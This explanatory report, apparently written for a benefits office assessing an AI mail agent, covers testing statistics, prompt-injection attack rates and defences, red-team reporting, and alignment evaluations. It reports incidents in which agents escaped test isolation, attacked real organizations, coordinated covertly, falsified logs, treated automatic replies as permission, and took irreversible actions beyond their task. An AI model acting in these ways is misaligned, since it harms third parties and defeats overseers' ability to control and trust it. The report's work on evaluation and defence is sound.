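When failures are rare, a small error in the grader's estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, false alarms would account for all of the observed 3%, and the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 99%, the corrected rate would be 2.5%. To measure specificity, staff might check 300 acceptable replies and find that the grader had wrongly flagged six. That suggests 98%, but the true value could easily be anywhere between 96% and 99%. For serious failures, it is better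 to have people read every flagged reply, which removes the false alarms. The office can then measure sensitivity by planting disclosures in some of the replies the grader checks and counting how many it flags, though planted disclosures may be easier to spot than real ones.

Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If a grader with 80% sensitivity flags nothing in 300 runs, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 1.2% instead of 1.0%, or 25 failures a day instead of 20.

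The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check AI graders against human marks on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which combines the two sets of marks. In its simplest form, the AI grader marks every run, people mark a random sample, and the assessor adjusts the grader's overall rate by the average difference between the human and AI marks in the sample. Suppose the grader flags 3% of 10,000 runs. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 30 and people find 13 failures. The adjustment is then −1.7 percentage points, and the estimate is again 1.3%. This method does not require the grader to be equally accurate on every kind of letter. The estimate still needs a bound, because people found only 13 failures.

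A wrong answer key can distort test results as much as a poor grader can. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the customer-service benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. The benefits office could have two staff members independently work out the expected result for each test letter, then drop or rewrite any letter on which they disagree.

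### How far current tests go

Official guidance now covers some of these methods, but none of it sets a pass mark for a government AI agent. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft came from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, which is now called CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

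Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by members of the team behind the reliability study, objects that the draft presents the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement and barring evaluators from presenting a single run as proof of reliable performance. *Beyond the Singular*, by Zhang, Cai and Chen, likewise criticizes benchmark scores that rest on one random answer per question. The objection is fair when the evaluator wants to know whether an agent's failures are systematic or random. But an office can bound its overall failure rate more tightly by running 1,000 letters once each than by running 100 letters ten times each.

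The Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on NIST's draft and recommends several runs per item, along with confidence intervals or standard errors. Tests of agents are outside its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

Most published tests of agents are too small to support the limit a benefits office needs. The table shows the upper bound each test would give if an agent got a perfect score. It counts tasks instead of runs. The last column is valid only if each test's tasks were a random sample of the office's mail, and none of the tests used such a sample.

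| Test | Tasks | Runs of each | Bound after a perfect score | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (reliability study) | 26 | 5 | 10.9% | 218 |
| General assistant tasks (reliability study) | 165 | 5 | 1.8% | 36 |
| Leaks and fraud (joint exercise, per language) | 156 | 1 | 1.9% | 38 |
| Generated safety scenarios | 1,072 | 1 in each of two settings | 0.3% | 6 |

These studies had other purposes. Seah and colleagues wanted to learn how to test agents, and they warned that their sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The office could still adapt some of their tasks. In one, the agent has to send information to someone who shares a name with other possible recipients, and the safe response is to ask which person is meant. The office could write a few hundred similarly ambiguous letters about people called Smith and count how often the agent passes them to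 staff instead of guessing.

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. In Jia and colleagues' test, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 47.1% of runs, but the researchers had designed every scenario to elicit unsafe behaviour, and a language model posing as a user kept up the pressure for up to four turns. The benefits office therefore shouldn't expect half its replies to be unsafe. But the result shows that agents often fail under pressure, and a random sample of ordinary mail might contain almost no letters that apply it. The office should test its agent on both ordinary mail and scenarios designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, and report the two failure rates separately.

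### What sampling cannot reach

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million letters, the office would need almost three million runs without a failure, about four years of its mail. By then it would probably have changed the model several times. Testing the whole agent can't provide the evidence for failures this rare, however well the office designs the test.

The office can sometimes lower the limit on possible disclosures by testing a narrower population. Suppose only 5% of records contain details about another person, and these account for 100 of the 2,000 letters a day. If the office draws its 300 test cases from this group alone and sees no failure, the 1% bound applies to those 100 letters, which leaves up to one disclosure a day instead of 20. The harness could also remove those details from the record before the model receives it, so that preventing disclosure would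 depend on a control outside the model.

Letters unlike any in the test are a harder problem, because repeating the test doesn't show how the agent will handle them. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose writing down an "operational envelope" for each agent. The envelope states what the agent may do, in which fields, under which rules and with how much independence. The test results apply only inside it. The mail agent's envelope might cover letters in English and Spanish about existing claims, and exclude appeals and scanned handwriting. The harness or the staff who sort the mail would then have to keep the excluded letters away from the agent.

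Testers miss a great deal even inside an envelope. Tuan and Sanyal had language models write test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, then counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered. Scenarios built from a formal description of the industry and its rules covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. The formal-description method's advantage over simply asking a model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

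They also describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. In a trial where nobody acted on its results, it handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. More tests with unaccented names would not have exposed the fault. A benefits office could miss a similar fault if all its test claimants had unaccented names such as Smith.

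Test conditions can differ from real ones in less obvious ways. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST's AI centre, warn that agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations. If the expected answers are stored where the mail agent can search, it may find them and pass without doing the task. The Network adds that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model's output never mentions it. Dummy records should therefore look like real ones, and the assessor should read the logs of some successful runs as well as those of the failures.

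These bounds also assume that nobody chooses letters to make the agent fail. If an attacker finds a letter that works in 1% of runs and sends it 100 times, it has a 63% chance of working at least once.

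## Testing against attackers who adapt

The claimant, Smith, is the person most likely to attack the rule about the former partner's address. He wants the address, he receives the agent's replies, and he can write again after every refusal.

Evaluators measure this danger with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent. A more skilled attacker, or one who knows the system prompt, will succeed more often, and almost any attacker is more likely to succeed with a hundred tries than with one. Readers therefore can't interpret the rate unless evaluators also report who the attackers were, what they knew and how many times they tried.

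### How tries add up

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the control fails only 0.1% of the time, that chance is about 10% over 100 tries and 63% over 1,000.

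Measured rates usually climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. VentureBeat gives figures for the next version, Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for two later models. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction from the single-try rate.

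| Model | One try | Several tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The gap probably exists because some attacks and some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose Smith has 100 differently worded letters. If each works in 1% of runs, sending them all gives him a 63% chance that at least one works. If one letter works every time and the other 99 never do, he will probably fail if he picks one letter and sends it 100 times, but he is certain to succeed if he sends each letter once. He can then reuse the one that worked. Testers should therefore report whether they repeated one attack or tried many.

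The office can limit the number of tries. If the harness sends a claimant's sixth letter in a month to staff, Smith has five tries a month, and at 1% each his chance of succeeding at least once is about 5%. But he could rent the same model and practise on it at home, where the limit would not apply.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The harness gives the model the system prompt, Smith's letter and the case record as one text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares attacks that exploit this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as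 a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

Prompt injection is hard to assess because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, so the assessor has no complete list of attacks to test against. David C warns against relying on lists of bad phrases for this reason. If a filter stops 1,000 known attack texts, the assessor learns that it recognizes those texts and perhaps others like them. An attacker who learns what the filter blocks will write something else.

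NIST's AI centre, CAISI, compared existing attacks with newly developed ones in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which the agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. A team that included testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%.

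The team had held those tasks back, so the 81% cannot come from fitting the attack to them. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, which included banking and travel. An attacker may therefore succeed without knowing much about the office's system.

CAISI also tested five malicious goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25. File theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the harmless email, so CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately.

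### Published defences under pressure

The 2025 test covered one model, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success close to zero. The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence, used the results of each round to improve the next, and set no tight limit on computing power. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

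| Kind of defence | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two ways of marking or repeating trusted text in the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| Four separate filters | Not compared here | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

Another defence runs the agent twice, the second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if both runs request the same action. Automated attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its full design. Keeping a defence's design secret may give an office some protection, but it added little in this case.

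Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could break each defence but did not measure the resources this would take, so their attack success rates do not predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences depend on a model's output, so the results are not evidence against a connector that ignores the model's choice of address.

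### What competitions measure

Public competitions attract a pool of attackers that no single laboratory could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Instructions planted in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of cases, compared with 5.7% for instructions that the user typed directly. When the researchers reused a selected set of the attacks, the success rate came close to 100% within ten queries for most models.

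*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with stricter rules, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The second condition matters to the benefits office, whose staff may see the agent's reply but not its tool requests.

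Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Other studies define success differently. Jia and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful whenever a judge rates the agent's conduct unsafe, so their average of 47.1% is not comparable with either rate.

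Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. I think the true upper bound is higher. The rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An expert with the same access would probably succeed more often than the average participant.

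The researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. For a benefits office buying tests, attacks that beat a strong model are worth trying on the office's own model, but resisting attacks collected from weak models is little evidence of security.

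CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions partly because newer models increasingly withstand the fixed attacks in public tests. Competitions also let a buyer compare how robust models are, which is useful because more capable models were not consistently more robust.

### Results for 2026 models

The newest models do much better against collected attacks. Gray Swan built a benchmark from competition entries that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that on this benchmark an attacker succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% with 15. Against the best model from another company, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time with 15 tries.

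Even these figures change when the test changes. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% over 15 tries. In September, its rate was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test setup had changed.

Adaptive attackers produce very different results. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. The company trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and ran it 200 times on each of them, then repeated the test with a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column shows the results with an added safeguard that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

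| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

An office choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would have preferred Opus 5 on the first result and Fable 5.1 on the second. The safeguard cut the share of attempts that succeeded against both models, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in almost every scenario.

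Anthropic describes the threat model as highly permissive. Real attackers seldom know the exact target, and many failed attempts may give them away. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast. This test also let the attacker train on the scenarios used for scoring, which the 2025 test by NIST's centre did not. Even so, the results show that a rate of 2.68% offered no assurance against a better attacker.

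When a safety filter on Fable 5.1 detects a possible cybersecurity request, the service passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the tests of Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8, and never through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An office that rents a model needs to know which model answered each letter, both in testing and in use.

OpenAI's newest figures look better still, but they measure something narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions (prompt injection) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If attempts were independent, an attacker with the remaining 0.21% chance per query would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so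 a different attacker might do better. OpenAI ran a harder test for jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. It used attackers it had kept out of training, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. The same design would suit tests of prompt injection.

### What a usable red-team report states

The benefits office's package contains a report on one week of attacks with planted instructions, carried out on the previous model version. An authorizing official can conclude very little from it. Suppose the office commissions a second exercise and asks for more detail:

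| Item | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Previous model | Current model, prompt, tools and filters, with a record of any fallback model |
| Access | Not stated | Testers read the prompt and connector rules and saw every tool request, but had no access to the model's weights |
| Goals | "Make the agent misbehave" | Obtain another person's address; send a reply elsewhere; file a false bank request on a test system |
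| Effort | One week | Four people, 160 hours and 4,000 letters, plus 200 automated tries per goal |
| Stopping rule | None | Use the full budget for each goal, even after a success |
| Severity | Not stated | Harm to the claimant or others, and whether staff could reverse it |
| Retest | None | Old attacks repeated and new ones written after each fix |

Testers should have generous access to the system. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in it, since a defence that works only while attackers don't understand it may not work for long. The office cannot supply the weights of a rented model, so the report should say that the tests did not cover an attacker who has them.

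Testing has to cover more than the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises testing connectors, search systems and uploads too. For each goal, the testers should count how often the model made a harmful request and how often the harness allowed it. If 300 letters get the model to request an outside address and the connector blocks all 300 requests, this counts as a failure of the model but not of the system. An official needs both numbers, because the number of harmful requests shows how much the system's security depends on the connector.

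A test team that stops at its first success has found one weakness and knows little about the others. The upper confidence bounds used for ordinary mail do not apply to attacks, so 300 failed tries show only that these testers could not succeed within that budget.

Retesting takes several runs because a successful attack often fails when repeated. In the 2026 competition, attacks on the more robust models worked again on the same model at least half the time. If an attack works in half of all runs, a single failure after the repair is weak evidence that the repair works, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the repair had done nothing. The testers should then look for new ways around the repair, as a real attacker would.

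### Running the attacks automatically

A red-team exercise with four people tests one version of the agent. An automated attacker can run after every change to the prompt or the model, which is the main reason for continuous red teaming. It can also repeat every attack that has worked before, to catch old weaknesses that return.

Such tools can now compete with human testers. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an older model, GPT-5.1, on a copy of the competition's scenarios that it had not used in training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite on a selected set of cases, where people succeeded in 100% and an automated search in 69%. However, their human result combines the attempts of more than 500 competition participants, and GPT-Red is a newer tool that OpenAI trained for the task. Both methods may therefore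 be useful, and an office that can afford only occasional exercises with people should probably hold them before the first authorization and after large changes.

If a developer trains a model against the same automated attacker that later tests it, a better score may show only that the model has learned to resist that attacker. The office should therefore keep some attacks private, as it does its test letters. An automated attacker rewarded by an AI grader can also learn to fool the grader instead of the agent, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. The test setup can be wrong too. Gray Swan found that earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models reason before answering, and Anthropic had published the results in previous system cards.

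An automated test in which no attack succeeds is still useful, but it shows only that this attacker failed to break the defence, not that the defence works.

### Reducing injection and limiting its effects

David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, and that whoever owns the risk must treat it as residual. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Schneier similarly thinks it may never be solved in general, but sees much better blocking in specific cases.

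Results in some specific cases are encouraging. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards on. In a later test of 110 scenarios, also with safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. However, the testers had developed those 110 sets of attacks against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the newer models.

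How reliable a defence must be depends on the harm one successful attack could do. Willison (2025) argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is not a security fix, because the correct defence against SQL injection works every time. He is plainly right about protecting the former partner's address, because Smith can keep trying and one success could put her in danger. But 99% is enough against a letter that tricks the agent into sending its author a rude reply.

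System design can deal with the first kind of harm even if the model remains just as easy to fool. Once the harness removes other people's details from the record, no number of letters from Smith can extract the address from it, and the office only has to test whether the removal works. Dziemian and colleagues also call for this type of defence, because some attacks in their competition worked across many models and tasks. However, staff must then handle letters that cannot be answered without those details.

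David C relays a more general rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Applying the rule strictly would leave the mail agent with almost nothing to do, because an unverified sender has no right to any case record. The office could let the agent use only information that staff would give an unverified caller, such as opening hours or the status of a form, and require proof of identity before it opens anything else. The red team could then focus on the harm still possible within those permissions, such as a false answer about a deadline that costs a claimant a month's payment.

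## Model alignment evaluations and the risk of the whole system

The mail agent could do harm without being attacked. While handling an ordinary letter, it could tell a claimant the wrong deadline or open a record it does not need. Developers test models for this kind of unwanted behaviour with alignment evaluations and publish the results in a system card. The benefits office's authorization package includes the provider's system card, and an authorizing official who reads that the model behaved well may conclude that the agent will too.

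### What an alignment evaluation measures

Alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment evaluation has to determine whether the model will misbehave when it has the chance. Testers usually write a plausible task that contains an opportunity to misbehave, run the model many times and review what it did.

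In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part in such research. UK AISI later found no spontaneous sabotage by two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It did not rule out that models undermine safety work in real use, because it had tested few scenarios and the models might have recognized the tests. When a test began with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

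A clean result therefore supports only the narrow claim that this version of the model, with these instructions and tools, did not misbehave in these scenarios at a rate above the upper confidence bound. The scenarios may also have little to do with benefits mail, since a sabotage test does not require the model to distinguish between two claimants with the same surname.

Developers can miss serious misconduct even in fields they test heavily. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how its models would behave during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be completed within its limits.

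### Four cases from 2026 and the safeguards that failed

Anthropic's tests are one of four cases from 2026 in which agents went beyond their task. In three of the cases, an organization was measuring how well agents could hack, so it gave the agents a simulated target and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The fourth case happened to an ordinary user.

OpenAI relied on isolation and monitoring. Its test agents ran in sealed environments, but they shared one credential for an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet. The agents used the server to leave messages for one another, exploited flaws in it to get online and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access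 in late May. An alert on June 27 led responders to one of the hacking tests, but they advised that it could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. It stopped the tests only after further alerts on July 19. The monitoring had detected problems several times, but the people who received the alerts did not realize how serious they were.

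Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests that Anthropic believed were isolated from the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic discovered the break-ins in a later review of 141,006 test runs, and the two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. It found that incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

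UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, it had judged this acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. UK AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself, but its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

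The last case needed no special conditions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell ABC News reports about an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo this when the user told it to. Nothing required the agent to ask before taking an action it could not reverse. The benefits office had a similar gap in permissions, because its agent's account could use the clerks' correction function.

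### Failures of the model and failures of the system

Lu and Bengio sort the failures into ten kinds. The level is where each failure mainly arose, though it may have had other causes. The cases in the table come from their account and the organizations' own reports. The last column gives a comparable failure for the mail agent.

| Failure | Level | Cases | In the mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal by an unintended route | Model | OpenAI, UK AISI, gym | Sends a standard reply to a hard letter and marks it as answered |
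| Deception | Model | OpenAI, UK AISI | Tells a claimant that staff have checked the case |
| Unplanned cooperation between agents | Both | OpenAI, UK AISI | One run leaves instructions in memory for the next |
| Unclear limits on the task | Both | Anthropic, UK AISI | The prompt does not state whose records it may open |
| Failure to stop or ask | Both | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI | Picks one Smith instead of passing the letter to staff |
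| Isolation with a way out | System | OpenAI, Anthropic | An old firewall rule lets the harness reach the internet |
| More access than the task needs | System | OpenAI, UK AISI, gym | The connector can search every case record |
| Weak identity checks | System | Anthropic | The payment system accepts an expired credential |
| Weak permission checks | System | OpenAI, gym | The agent can correct an account number |
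| Late or ineffective monitoring | System | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI | Nobody reads Friday's alert until Monday |

An alignment evaluation could have revealed in advance only the five kinds of problem that involve the model, and three of those only in part. Testing a model would not reveal that a booking system skips a permission check.

The organizations' reports mostly support this classification but change some details. Lu and Bengio write that OpenAI's evaluations continued until the investigation of July 19, but OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July and then restarted them, which makes its response look worse. Lu and Bengio also place Anthropic's incidents mainly at the system level. That was Anthropic's own first reading, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind after replaying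 the runs from chosen points. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had continued even when this could do harm. The evidence for the gym case is weaker than for the others because it depends on press reports.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the OpenAI case with a researcher from Redwood Research, examining about 1,300 transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR agrees with Lu and Bengio that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, whereas OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions.

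The two investigations also differ about the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the two reports may refer to different logs. Either way, the benefits office has another reason to check its harness's log against the payment system's.

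### From a tested model to a deployed agent

An official who relies on a model's good evaluation results assumes that the model will behave the same way in the agent. Every difference between the test and the deployment weakens that assumption.

The most obvious difference between a model and an agent is that the agent has tools. A model without them can only write something harmful, while an agent can send it or act on it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a benchmark on which 16 agents scored 68.4% for the safety of their content but 30.4% for the safety of their behaviour. They do not attribute the gap to a single cause, and the benchmark dates from 2024, so today's agents may score very differently. They argue that no single layer of protection can be enough, because some of the facts that make an action safe or unsafe become available only while the agent is working.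 For example, a model cannot learn in training which of two claimants called Smith moved house this morning.

Tools also bring ordinary software flaws, which can combine with the model's weaknesses. In July 2025, NIST's CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using. Someone reviewing only the code might have dismissed the flaws, and testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

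A different prompt or harness can also change how a model behaves, sometimes for the better. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the harness and system prompt of a commercial product instead of a plain research prompt. OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together, so the result does not show which helped. The benefits office writes its own harness and prompt, so it cannot assume they would have the same effect.

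Clear instructions do not always work either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, with its filters off, completed an attack through outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only listed, local parts of the simulation.

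GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Someone evaluating the model alone might count the request for permission as good conduct. In the mail agent, the outcome would depend on what the harness sends back when no staff member answers.

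Short tests with solvable tasks can miss what an agent does when it gets stuck. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also tended to be more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Anthropic's agents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run. The mail agent spends far less time on a letter, but it will also meet tasks it cannot complete, such as a question about a record that another division has deleted. The office can limit the number of rounds per letter and send unfinished letters to staff.

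Testing one agent at a time does not show how agents influence each other. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have had no contact, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Lu and Bengio quote an agent that noted in its reasoning that an attack was out of scope, then added, "Peers doing it. We should continue." Nobody ran the same agents without the message board, so how much they influenced each other is unknown. But if the benefits office runs 20 copies of its agent with a shared memory store, a note from one copy can influence the rest, and a test of a single copy would not show this.

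### When a model recognizes a test

A model that notices signs that it is being tested might behave better than it would in use, which would hide a fault. It might also behave worse because it believes no real person can be harmed. Investigators of Mythos 5 had to determine whether its attacks had this innocent explanation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. In simulated replays, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers edited the summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according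 to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Other models behaved better under similar conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the attack from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. In a different simulated exercise, which had no solution within its stated limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

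The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If the targets had been real, they might have stopped or might have found an excuse to continue, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible advice for an authorizing official, because a model that wrongly labels real people as simulated in a test could do the same in service.

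Newer models may be more likely to recognize when they are being tested. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but if a model recognizes more of the tests, the same score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

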